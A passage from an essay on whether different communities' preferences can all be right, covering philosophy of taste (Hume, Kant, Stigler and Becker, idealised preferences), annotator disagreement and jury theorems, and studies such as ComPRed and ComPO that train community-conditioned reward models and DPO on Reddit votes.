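The wording may also have influenced the results. If I *find* a painting beautiful and you don't, we can both be correct about our own reactions. Cova and colleagues checked this with 214 Americans, some of whom read about a disagreement over a painting and others about whether a distant tower was round. Only 13 per cent said exactly one person was correct about the painting, against 70.2 per cent for the tower. In a further test with 103 people, the speakers in the disagreement said the painting *was*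 or *was not* beautiful, and the figure for the painting rose to 23.3 per cent. Most people still rejected the idea that one side must be right. But nearly 30 per cent had missed the obvious answer about the tower, so the question probably confused some participants.

In *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test*, Contesi, Terrone and colleagues object that the survey measured what people say about judgments of beauty, not how they behave. People who say there is no disputing about taste still dispute about it, defer to experts and dismiss some opinions as absurd. Contesi and colleagues compare them to employers who sincerely reject racism but pass over applicants with black-sounding names. Cova and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and suggested that people who argue about beauty may only be trying to change each other's attitudes.

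Both kinds of evidence are relevant to relativism as a theory of what words mean, because speakers determine how a language works. Behaviour is probably the better evidence, since people can follow a rule of their language without being able to state it. Neither kind can show whether a standard of beauty exists. A majority could be wrong about that, and philosophers are divided. In an earlier survey that Cova and colleagues cite, 41 per cent of philosophers called aesthetic value objective and 34.5 per cent called it subjective. Opinions about beauty are also weak evidence of how people regard answers to political or medical questions.

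### Keeping every annotator's label

Researchers who build language datasets usually ask several annotators to label each item, for example as offensive or not, then keep the majority's label and discard the rest. Perspectivism is the practice of keeping the minority's labels too.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty made an early case for this view in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which attacked the "myth" that every item has one correct label. Many of their examples came from medicine. Annotators read sentences that mentioned a drug and a disease and decided whether each sentence expressed the relation "treats". They disagreed more when the sentence was vague, so their disagreement carried information about the sentence. That gives researchers a reason to keep the differing labels, but it does not make a drug's effect depend on anyone's standard.

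Barbara Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) argued that researchers should distinguish legitimate variation from annotation errors. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), by Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile, described a weak and a strong form of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many labels for each item but eventually reduce them to one. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. The 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a competition whose organisers include Basile and Plank, asked systems to predict both the overall spread of labels and the labels of individual annotators.

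Preference datasets fall at different points on this scale. ComPRed keeps the differences between subreddits, while Spangher and colleagues still grouped personal preference with noise in 2026.

The practical advice to keep the labels does not depend on the philosophical claim that each label is right relative to someone. A researcher who believes in one correct label still has a reason to keep the minority's, since the minority may be right. The philosophical claim also needs more care, because some labels are not right even relative to the people who gave them. In VariErr NLI (2024), a dataset by Plank and several colleagues, annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by how the first bore on the truth of the second, and explained their choices. In a second round they judged whether the explanations made sense, and they rejected some of their own. A relativist can accept such mistakes,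 as Kölbel does in the case of the forgotten film star, but they mean that a researcher cannot simply assume a recorded label reflects the annotator's standard.

### Which community counts?

Ana may also read r/History, vote in r/askliberal and belong to a church. If an answer is right only relative to a community, it is unclear which of her communities determines the right answer for her. As a member of both history forums, she seems entitled to call A both better and worse than B.

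One reply is that the setting determines which standard applies, so when she votes on r/AskHistorians, she should use that forum's standard. This works well for votes but is less helpful when Ana and Ben argue about the two answers on a train, where they have no special reason to use either forum's standard.

Another reply is to use Ana's own standard, whatever mixture of influences produced it. Kölbel assigns perspectives to individual thinkers, and MacFarlane usually relies on the taste of the person making the assessment, though he allows for the shared taste of a group. This reply removes the conflict but gives up the claim that *communities* make answers right. A community's standard becomes a summary of its members' standards, and the summary is more accurate the more they agree, which researchers can measure.

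Anyone who holds that an answer is right only relative to a community has to say what the community's standard is. The rules and aims that members accept are a better candidate than whatever most members upvote. If upvotes set the standard, a member of r/History who thinks that the forum overrates short answers is wrong by definition, which is as implausible as using John's survey to refute Mary. If accepted rules and aims set it, an unsourced joke with 5,000 upvotes on r/AskHistorians would still be a poor answer, because that forum expects sources. On this account, votes can be mistaken, and a dataset of votes is only indirect evidence of what is right relative to the community.

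### Agreement and false figures

Kölbel, Lasersohn and MacFarlane all accept that a forum cannot make a false immigration figure true, even "for its members", by agreeing on it. Kölbel says that if one person correctly believes there are 25 chairs in a room, nobody else can correctly believe there are not. He makes all truth relative to perspectives for the sake of uniformity, but requires every perspective to give the same result on a subject like chairs. Lasersohn writes a similar restriction into his formal rules, so that whether the chili is tasty can vary with the judge but whether it contains pork cannot. MacFarlane also believes in an objective world that science can investigate. He notes that the charge that relativism refutes itself applies to the much stronger view that nothing is true absolutely.

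Many forum answers combine facts and values, and Lasersohn's formula can handle both because it makes truth depend on the world as well as the judge. A forum that values accuracy above everything else might prefer answer A because its members believe A's false immigration figure. With that forum as judge, "A is better" is false in the actual world, even if every member accepts it. Relativism therefore allows a whole community to be wrong about which answer is better by its own standard. If a forum didn't care about accuracy, the relativist would have to grant that A might be better by its standard, but would still hold that the figure was false.

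These theories lack a reliable test for which judgments vary with the judge. Lasersohn offers no firm criterion and deliberately leaves "good" and "beautiful" aside. Kölbel thinks people learn which subjects permit faultless disagreement as they learn to speak. That is plausible for ice cream and chairs, but competent speakers disagree about whether morality and politics belong with ice cream or with chairs. If members of r/askliberal and r/Conservative each think the other side is mistaken about immigration, the way people talk about chili gives them little reason to stop thinking so.

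## The case that one standard lies behind differing preferences

Members of r/askliberal and r/Conservative who think the other side is mistaken about immigration assume that one standard applies to both forums. Mackie thought the best explanation for disagreement was that no such standard exists. Defenders of the single-standard view explain it in other ways. People who build datasets usually attribute disagreement to noise, and Hume attributed it to poor judges. Some economists argue that people with the same tastes choose differently because their circumstances differ, and some philosophers argue that people would want the same things if they knew more and reasoned better.

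### Gold labels and juries

A gold label is the answer that the people running an annotation project treat as correct. It may come from an expert or be the answer most annotators gave. Managers use gold labels to score models and check annotators. To check annotators, they often mix in a few items with known answers and drop anyone who misses too many.

Checking annotators against gold labels works well for reading house numbers off photographs, since somebody who types 41 for 47 was probably careless. For preferences, it can create agreement by removing people who disagree. Ana preferred a long answer on the fall of Rome with citations (A), while Ben preferred a lively paragraph (B). If the manager likes citations and makes A the gold label, annotators who share Ben's taste fail the check and leave. Those who stay agree with one another more than the original group did, and their agreement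 looks like evidence that A was right.

A better justification for taking the majority's answer is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every judge has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the judges are right or wrong independently of one another. As the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent.

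Take three judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. The chance that two particular judges are right and the other is wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147. Any of the three could be the one who is wrong, so the chance of exactly two being right is three times that, or 0.441. Therefore

P(majority right) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

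If three judges decide independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five judges the figure rises to 83.7 per cent, and with 101 the majority is wrong on fewer than one question in 50,000. But if each judge is right only 30 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 21.6 per cent of the time, and adding judges lowers its accuracy further.

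Real judges are rarely independent. If two of the three copy the third, the panel is right only 70 per cent of the time. People who vote in secret and never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading article. Dietrich (2008) argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities justifies both of Condorcet's assumptions. Treating the judges as independent requires holding fixed whatever influences them all, including the article. But where the article misleads, each judge is probably wrong, so the assumption about competence fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theorem that allows for shared influences, under which a very large group is only as accurate as its shared evidence. If that evidence misleads on one question in five and helps on the others, the majority's accuracy will never pass 80 per cent, however many judges join.

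Applying any of these theorems to preferences raises a more basic problem, because they all assume that there is a right answer. Without one, "right 70 per cent of the time" has no meaning, and the votes cannot show whether one exists. Suppose that A is the better answer and each judge has a 70 per cent chance of recognising it. Now suppose instead that neither answer is better and 70 per cent of people prefer A. If a researcher picks three judges at random, the chance that most of them choose A is 78.4 per cent in both cases. Every pattern of votes has the same probability in one case as in the other, so the researcher cannot tell which supposition is true, however many judges vote once each on this pair.

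The theorem can be used again if the judges are trying to be right about something else. The encyclopedia notes that voters in a presidential election might be deciding who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. Similarly, a panel can be right or wrong about what most members of a forum prefer, and the theorem explains why larger opinion polls are more reliable. A panel can also be right or wrong about what best fits r/AskHistorians' rules, provided that the rules came before the vote. But neither fact would make A the right answer for r/History.

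The noise theory predicts that majorities in two large communities will rarely disagree. If both communities consist of independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time about the same question, two panels of three will reach opposite verdicts on about a third of questions, while two panels of 101 will almost never do so. A reversal that persists with thousands of voters on each side is therefore strong evidence against random error. A defender of the theory can still say that members of one forum share the same misleading evidence, but then has to identify that evidence and show that it misleads.

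### Hume's true judges

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), agrees with subjectivists that beauty is not a quality in things themselves. He sets out their view that everyone's feelings about an object are equally right, but doubts that anyone holds it consistently. A person who ranked the poet John Ogilby level with Milton would seem as absurd as one who called a pond as large as the ocean. (Hume was less fortunate with his other example. He thought it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, and Bunyan has since had at least as many admirers.)

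Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show how one person's taste can be better than another's. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. The kinsmen had what Hume calls delicacy, the ability to notice every ingredient in a mixture, however faint. He adds that they would have had this ability even if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders.

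The key shows that there was leather and iron in the wine, but not that they made it worse. A third drinker might have noticed both flavours and enjoyed them. Hume answers that some qualities are naturally fitted to please human beings, and that the rules of art generalise from what has pleased people in all countries and ages. A critic can show a doubter that a rule explains works he already admires and also applies to the work he failed to appreciate. The argument depends on the empirical claim that people are built alike.

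Hume argues that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, who have delicacy, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, good sense and freedom from prejudice. He admits that such judges are rare and that it is awkward to say how to recognise them, but he insists that whether someone is a true judge is a question of fact. He is right about some of the qualities, because an observer can find out how much poetry a critic has read, or whether a taster can detect a trace of iron, without first deciding which poems or wines are good. Prejudice is harder to establish independently, since each of two rival forums may treat the other's verdict as proof of prejudice.

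To be free from prejudice, a critic must also take up the point of view for which a work was made. When he reads an old speech, he must imagine himself in the orator's audience. He must also judge each work by its purpose, which is to instruct in history and to persuade in eloquence. A true judge might therefore say that A is the better reference and B the better introduction. Ana and Ben could both accept this, and their forums' votes would not be evidence of different standards.

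Hume concedes that some differences would remain even among good judges. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. Some people like concise writing and others like ornament, and most prefer stories about the customs of their own age and country to stories about foreign ones. Hume says that preferences that come from temperament are innocent and that no standard can decide between them. Many of the differences between two joke forums would be of this kind.

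He does not extend the same tolerance to morals. He says a poem that describes vicious conduct without disapproval is worse for it, whatever people thought in the poet's time, and that a man who is confident of his moral standard may rightly refuse to set it aside for any writer. But members of r/askliberal and r/Conservative may be equally confident, and their confidence doesn't show which of them is right.

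On Hume's view, a disagreement between two communities should shrink when only their most practised and discerning members judge. It should also shrink with time, as it did for Homer, who was admired in Athens and Rome and still admired in Paris and London two thousand years later. Lasting disagreement among the best judges on both sides would count against Hume, unless it came from temperament or custom. A researcher would have to say in advance which differences temperament or custom could explain, for example by predicting that preferences will vary with readers' ages. Otherwise a defender could excuse any lasting disagreement, and the view could not be tested. Agreement among experts would not prove Hume right, since people who study the same art often learn from the same books and teachers.

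### Kant on wine and beauty

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant separates matters of taste that are personal from those that are not. He calls a thing agreeable if it pleases the senses. A man who says that Canary wine is agreeable should accept the correction that it is agreeable *to him*, and it would be foolish to quarrel with someone who dislikes it. But someone who calls a building or a poem beautiful demands that everyone else agree, so Kant thinks it would be ridiculous to say that a poem is beautiful "for me".

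The demand that others share our pleasure in beauty is hard to justify, because Kant agrees with Hume that beauty is a matter of feeling and thinks that no proof can establish it. He answers that this pleasure comes from a free interplay of imagination and understanding, faculties everyone needs in order to know anything, and does not depend on appetite or any personal interest in the object. A person who has put private interests aside can therefore expect others to feel the same pleasure. This last step is weak, because people might share these faculties and still respond to different poems, just as people who all have a sense of taste disagree about olives.

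Kant's view predicts little about votes because it concerns how people ought to respond. If two poetry forums disagree about which of two poems is beautiful, he can say that one has judged badly or has confused the beautiful with the agreeable. His account of what people mean when they call something beautiful is easier to test, and the survey by Cova and colleagues is evidence against it. Few people in the survey thought that only one side of a disagreement about beauty was correct.

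### The same tastes at different prices

Two people can also choose differently without either having poor judgment. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, reinterpret the saying that there is no arguing about tastes. They suggest that people don't argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are there and are the same for everyone. In their view, when two people choose differently, an economist should look for a difference in their incomes or in what the options cost them.

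The theory distinguishes between what people buy and what they ultimately want. A music lover buys records and concert tickets, but what he wants is the appreciation of music, which he has to produce for himself with time and skill. Write M for the amount of appreciation he produces and Z for everything else he wants. Then

U = U(M, Z), where M depends on t and S

Here U is how well off he is by his own judgment, t is the time he spends on music, and S is his skill as a listener. The function U stays the same throughout his life. But listening increases S, so an hour of music produces more appreciation for an experienced listener than for a beginner. Because the same appreciation now takes less time, he consumes more of it. He has only become better at getting something he always wanted, although he appears to have acquired a taste for music.

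The same explanation can apply when two people rank answers in opposite orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben both want to understand why Rome fell, and that both subtract 1 unit from an answer's value for each minute of reading. Ana knows the period well. The long answer takes her 10 minutes and adds 30 units of understanding, for a net gain of 20. The short answer takes her 1 minute and adds only 5 units, because she already knew most of it, for a net gain of 4. Ben has to look up names and places, so the long answer takes him 20 minutes and adds 25 units, for a net gain of 5. The short answer takes him 1 minute and adds 10 units, for a net gain of 9. Ana prefers the long answer and Ben prefers the short one, though their tastes are identical.

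Stigler and Becker treat habit, advertising and fashion similarly. Gathering information takes effort, so sticking to a routine is often worthwhile, and older people change their ways less because they have fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. Advertising changes what consumers believe a product will do for them. People who follow fashion want social distinction, and have to keep spending on it because others do too.

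"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" admits that its thesis has no direct proof and asks economists to judge it by how much it explains. Most of its cases concern changes over time. It does not examine whether tastes differ systematically between groups, which is the question that two subreddits raise, but it claims that assuming such differences has never helped explain any significant behaviour. It also calls for an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, which is a large gap in a theory of uniform tastes. The theory is hard to refute, because an economist who finds no difference in prices or incomes can always suppose a difference in some unmeasured skill.

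Even if Stigler and Becker were right about everything, there might still be no single correct answer, because a shared standard gives everyone the same ranking only if their circumstances are also the same. Ana and Ben share one standard, but their circumstances differ, so by that standard A is better for her and B is better for him.

The single-standard theory predicts that preference reversals will follow differences in knowledge, available time and beliefs about what each answer offers. If researchers matched members of two forums on all three and their preferences still differed by forum, the simplest explanation would be that the two groups want different things.

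### What people would want if they knew more

Idealised preferences are those a person would have with full information and sound reasoning. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Her good is more plausibly what she would want if she knew this than what she wants now. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, discusses a refinement by Peter Railton, in which a person's good is what his fully informed self would want him to want in his actual situation. For example, an informed self with a trained palate may want expensive wine for himself but not for his actual self, who would enjoy it too little to justify the price.

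These theories do not by themselves provide one standard for everyone, because two people might know everything and still want different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, points out that how much information a theory requires is a separate question from whether it gives everyone the same answer.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would share at least some of these desires. He says that without such convergence, no claims about reasons would be true. He thinks we can have some confidence in this convergence because moral argument tends to bring people into agreement.

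Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith has justified neither the claim that reasons require convergence nor the claim that convergence is likely. *Converging on values* (1999) is also pessimistic about convergence. In one of Shemmer's examples, a fully informed person undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require. If reason leaves such choices open, two people can reason perfectly and still end up with different preferences. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues that moral commitments do not need convergence, because people can hold them without expecting every rational agent to accept them. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, says that his earlier account of how reason can criticise the things people want for their own sake was wrong, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

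One of Rosati's objections to the fully informed self, which she calls the Ideal Advisor, is that people may not care what it wants for them. To understand how a tactless woman hurts her friends, her advisor must be able to feel for them. If the woman lacks that ability, she may not care what her advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate lover wants her to. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what kind of person to be are part of her motivation, so if the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a motive for listening.

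Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. A person can try licorice and then peach ice cream without changing much, but a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others call for different characters. Anyone who could fully appreciate both lives would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994, arguing that an adviser who had already experienced many first kisses could not experience another as someone who had never kissed anybody would. Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments affect only theories that require a person to know everything about her options, and that a theory could instead require her to know only what she is capable of knowing. This makes the adviser possible but convergence less likely, because people are capable of knowing different things.

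Enoch, who defended moral realism against Mackie, asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that preferences determine what is good should idealise them. He compared idealising preferences to charging a watch's battery, which makes the watch more reliable because the correct time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery would not matter. In the same way, he argued, correcting a person's information makes sense if her preferences are a guide to an independent truth about value, but not if they determine what is valuable.

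Sobel replies that an uninformed preference is really for the thing as the person falsely imagines it, rather than for the thing itself. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, and the testers could do this without believing that she ought to prefer a particular flavour. Enoch maintained his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

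Neither Sobel's position nor Enoch's gives the single-standard view much support. If Sobel is right, idealising preferences reveals each taster's favourite flavour, and there is no reason to expect everyone to have the same one. On Enoch's view, idealised preferences are at best evidence of a standard that exists independently of them, and defenders of the single-standard view still have to say what that standard is.

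The convergence claim implies that members of r/askliberal and r/Conservative would rank the two answers to the immigration question alike if they knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can give both sides more information and time to discuss it. If their preferences stayed just as far apart, the claim would be less plausible, though a defender could say that they were still far from fully informed. If their preferences came together, a sceptic could ask whether they had found the better answer or only influenced one another, as Stevenson thought members of a community do.

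## Whether communities prefer different responses

The subjectivist's argument begins with the claim that communities rank the same responses differently. Data can test this claim more directly than the rest of the argument, but very little of the existing evidence comes from two communities judging the same two responses.

### Forums picked for their differences

Kumar and colleagues built ComPRed to study how preferences diverge. It contains about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits, which they chose by hand and sorted into five groups, expecting a different kind of divergence in each. The science forums differ in how specialized they are, so the same question might get more technical answers in r/StringTheory than in r/science. The finance forums differ in their members' incomes and goals. For example, r/personalfinance gives general advice, while r/financialindependence is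 for people who hope to retire early. The history forums differ partly in their rules, the political forums in their values, and the forums on gender and sexuality in who their members are.

More than half of the pairs are in the gender and sexuality group, and one subreddit in that group, r/childfree, supplies about four times as many pairs as all the history forums combined.

Kumar and colleagues kept only threads that start with a question, and only direct replies to it. They removed adult content, pinned posts, text in other languages, and anything containing an image, a link or the word "Reddit". They also removed edited or deleted comments and comments by the person who asked the question. They took at most five pairs from each thread.

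One of ComPRed's filters probably hides some differences between communities. It drops any pair in which one comment has more than five times as many sentences as the other. This stops a model from learning just to prefer long comments, but it would also exclude the long and short answers about Rome that divided Ana and Ben. If r/AskHistorians and r/History differ mainly in the length they prefer, ComPRed will understate the difference. Removing comments with links may also hide differences over sources.

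### What the name of the community adds

If communities reward different things, a model given the community's name should predict its votes better. Kumar and colleagues tested this by training two reward models for each group, both based on Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta. One received only the post and the comment, and the other also received the subreddit's name. They measured how often each model gave the higher score to the comment with more votes. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

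| Group | Subreddits | Training pairs | Test pairs | Accuracy without name | Accuracy with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 37 | 706,981 | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63 | 242,485 | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Finance | 11 | 232,306 | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Science | 71 | 160,854 | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 5 | 28,645 | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |

The name helped in every group, but not by much. In science it produced about four more correct predictions out of 4,263.

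Some of these gains could be luck. Because both models were tested on the same pairs, how much chance matters depends on how often their answers differed. If they differed on a fifth of the pairs, chance alone would typically shift the gap between their scores by about 60 pairs in gender and sexuality, 36 in politics and 12 in history. The actual gaps were about 220, 50 and 8. On that assumption, the gain in gender and sexuality is real, the gain in politics is doubtful, and the gain in history is indistinguishable from zero.

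A small gain does not prove that reversals are rare, because even with the name the models predict votes poorly. Suppose that two political forums of equal size disagree about a share r of all pairs, and that nothing in a post gives its forum away. On the disputed pairs, a model without the name is right for one forum and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 per cent. If a model with the name scores 64.2 per cent on every kind of pair, then

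gain = r × (64.2 − 50)

and a gain of 0.8 points means that r is about 5.6 per cent. The real share could be higher, since many posts do give the forum away and the model without the name can then work out who is voting.

The real share could also be zero, because a forum's name reflects more than its members' taste. The finance group includes r/ukpersonalfinance and r/ausfinance. If somebody asks how to save for retirement without mentioning a country, a comment about British pensions will win in the first forum and one about Australian pensions in the second. The name helps a model predict both results, but members of the two forums would agree about which comment suits a British reader. The results differ because members are answering different questions, as defenders of a single standard would expect.

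Later studies with other methods also found modest gains. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, half from the top 5 per cent by score and half from the bottom 70 per cent. It measured how often a model ranks a random comment from the top group above a random one from the bottom group, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together, while separate models for each subreddit averaged 0.74. The separate models did slightly better even though each learned from 4,000 comments and the combined one from 60,000.

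Goyal and colleagues also gave two small language models the subreddit's name and description, which raised their scores for predicting votes from 0.65 to 0.66 and from 0.64 to 0.65. Adding the comment that each one replied to raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.70, a larger improvement than the subreddit information gave.

*The Language of Approval* (2025), by Goyal, Charlotte Lambert and Eshwar Chandrasekharan, reports a larger difference, with an average of 0.726 for separate models and 0.654 for a combined one. But the combined model did better for some communities. Those that did better with their own model were, on average, about 50 per cent further from typical Reddit posts in topic. A community can discuss unusual topics without having unusual preferences, so this result fits either explanation of why the name helps.

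Goyal and colleagues found something closer to a reversal, in that some features of language predict approval in one type of community and disapproval in another. In a check with human judges, *PrefPalette* reports that wordier comments did slightly better in r/AskHistorians (a correlation of 0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06). However, long comments in the two communities differ in subject and setting, so these correlations don't show that the communities would disagree about the same response.

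### Direct preference optimisation and ComPO

Kumar and colleagues also trained models to write answers for particular communities. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. In the usual procedure, developers train a reward model to score responses, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. DPO needs no separate reward model because it calculates the scores from the language model's own probabilities.

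Write p₀(A | x) for the probability that the starting model gives to response A after prompt x, and p(A | x) for the probability that the model gives it during training. In the usual procedure, the ideal final model makes p(A | x) proportional to

p₀(A | x) · exp(s(A) / β)

where s(A) is the reward model's score and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. A response with a high score becomes more probable than it was, and a large β keeps the change small. Rearranging gives

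s(A) = β · log(p(A | x) / p₀(A | x)) + c(x)

where c(x) depends on the prompt but not on the response. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so c(x) cancels:

s(A) − s(B) = β · [log(p(A | x) / p₀(A | x)) − log(p(B | x) / p₀(B | x))]

Training puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and applies the same penalty as for a reward model. At the start, p and p₀ are equal, so the difference is 0, the predicted chance that A wins is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.69. Suppose A won, and training doubles A's probability and halves B's. With β at 0.1, the value Kumar and colleagues used, the difference becomes 0.14, the predicted chance rises to 0.53, and the penalty falls to 0.63.

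To give A a 0.73 probability of winning, the model would have to make A about 22,000 times more probable relative to B than it was at the start. Small changes to the probability of each word can produce a change this large, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its words.

Kumar and colleagues' method, ComPO, adds the subreddit's name to the prompt throughout this process, as in their reward model. This changes p(A | x) to p(A | community, x).

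For each group, they compared ComPO with a DPO model trained the same way but without the subreddit names. They gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name, a question and two answers in random order, and asked it to pick the answer that would get more upvotes there. It picked ComPO's answer 62.3 per cent of the time in history, 59.7 in politics, 56.7 in finance, 55.6 in science and 55.0 in gender and sexuality. Gender and sexuality had the largest gain from the name on the first test and the smallest on the second, so the two tests don't consistently show where communities differ most.

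The names had little effect on models that only learned to imitate well-received comments. In finance, science and politics, an imitating model with the name won almost exactly half its comparisons against one without it. The names helped only after the models had also learned from less well-received comments.

Kumar and colleagues next gave ComPO the name of the wrong forum, picked at random from the same group. The answer it wrote with the right name beat the one it wrote with the wrong name 58.8 per cent of the time in politics, 56.2 in history, 55.8 in science, 54.0 in gender and sexuality and 52.2 in finance. This test is fairer than the first because the same model wrote both answers and had a forum name each time. Some of the swaps must have changed very little, since the finance group includes both r/financialindependence and r/fire, which are about retiring early. Other swaps would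 have changed the relevant facts, for example by sending a British question to the Australian forum.

The judge may also be unreliable. In *PrefPalette*, GPT-4o, a later model, used the approach of Kumar and colleagues to pick the comment with more votes, and was right only 57.9 per cent of the time across 45 subreddits. A judge with that accuracy, whose mistakes favour neither side, could not give any model a win rate above 57.9 per cent, even one that always wrote the better answer. ComPO's win rates in history and politics were above this limit.

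GPT-4 may have been a better judge of those forums, since GPT-4o scored 66.8 per cent on r/AskHistorians. Or ComPO's answers may have matched a stereotype of each forum that GPT-4 had learned from its training text, in which case the win rates would partly measure agreement between two language models about what conservatives like.

### Asking people instead

Kumar and colleagues also used human judges. They could not recruit enough members of each subreddit, so they hired Reddit users who resembled them, such as women for r/AskWomen and conservatives for r/Conservative. Of these judges, 58 per cent used the subreddit at least occasionally and 13 per cent used it daily. Newcomers spent five to ten minutes reading the subreddit first. Three people judged each question, and there were about 30 questions for each of eight subreddits, which gave 717 judgments.

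The human judges picked ComPO's answer 46.5 per cent of the time and the plain DPO model's 37.1 per cent of the time, and called the rest ties. ComPO's lead was widest in r/Conservative, where it won 44 of 87 judgments and the plain DPO model won 24. The human judgments were mixed in the history forums, where ComPO had done best when GPT-4 was the judge.

Part of ComPO's overall lead may have come from better writing. At least one judge marked 18.8 per cent of the plain model's answers as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 14.2 per cent of ComPO's.

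The judges' agreement was low, at 0.36 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even this figure overstates how much they agreed, because when agreement on a batch was very low, Kumar and colleagues recruited more judges and kept the three who agreed best. This removes disagreement, just as dropping annotators who miss the gold label does. The low agreement does not show that members of these subreddits have different tastes, though, because the judges were predicting votes and some of them may have predicted badly.

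In one case, all the judges favoured ComPO's response to someone in r/Conservative who had asked for a news source that is right about 90 per cent of the time. The plain model recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others, while ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. The judges were very likely right about which list r/Conservative would upvote. But how often a news source is right is a question of fact, so if r/Conservative and r/askliberal ranked the two lists in opposite orders, at least one forum would probably be mistaken.

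### When the question gives the forum away

ComPO's win rates are far from 100 per cent, and Kumar and colleagues suspected that the subreddit's name is often redundant because the post already makes it clear, as with a question about root canals in r/dentistry. To check, they trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the post alone. It identified r/dentistry posts perfectly but scored only 31 out of 100 for r/Conservative, on a measure that counts both missed posts and false alarms.

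ComPO was less likely to beat its rival when the classifier gave the right subreddit a higher probability. The relationship is statistically significant but weak. If ComPO wins 56 per cent of the time on posts where that probability is 0.9, the coefficient Kumar and colleagues report implies a win rate of about 57 per cent on posts where it is 0.09. The subreddit's name helps less when the question already reveals the community, but this explains only a small part of why the name doesn't help more.

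### Reversals inferred but not observed

ComPRed's main limitation is that it doesn't include votes from two communities on the same pair of comments. It records votes on one pair in r/askliberal and on a different pair, under a different post, in r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues say of their immigration example that the same two comments would receive "vastly different upvotes" in the two forums. This assumption behind the dataset is plausible, but the dataset doesn't test it.

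Their evidence for reversals is therefore indirect and depends on two inferences. The first is that communities probably reward different things, because the name improves predictions. The second is that communities that reward different things would probably rank some pairs in opposite orders. The pension example shows how the first inference can fail. The second can fail because two communities can weigh the same qualities differently and still agree on nearly every pair. For example, a forum that cares a lot about sources and one that cares only a little will both prefer the sourced answer when everything else is equal.

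The pairs may also understate disagreement between communities, because people write for the forum they are in. An answer that r/askliberal would love may never appear in r/Conservative, so the votes there may show only which conservative answers members prefer, not what they would think of a liberal one. Reversals could be much more common among all possible answers than among those that members post.

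An easy way to estimate the number of reversals would be to give the reward model each pair of responses twice, with a different subreddit's name each time, and count how often its predicted preference changes. The model is wrong about a third of the time, so researchers would still have to check these predictions against the preferences of real members.

### Jokes, refusals and bullet points

Researchers can also compare what groups think of a feature, such as a joke, even if the groups judged different pairs of responses. Each group only needs to have judged some pairs in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it.

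*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) analysed seven preference datasets this way. One consists of Reddit votes from the Stanford collections, and another comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. In PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators talked with chatbots about values and chose between the replies. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains comparisons for training a helpful and harmless assistant. PKU-SafeRLHF concerns safety, and the seventh dataset is the mixture of data used for a model called Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems.

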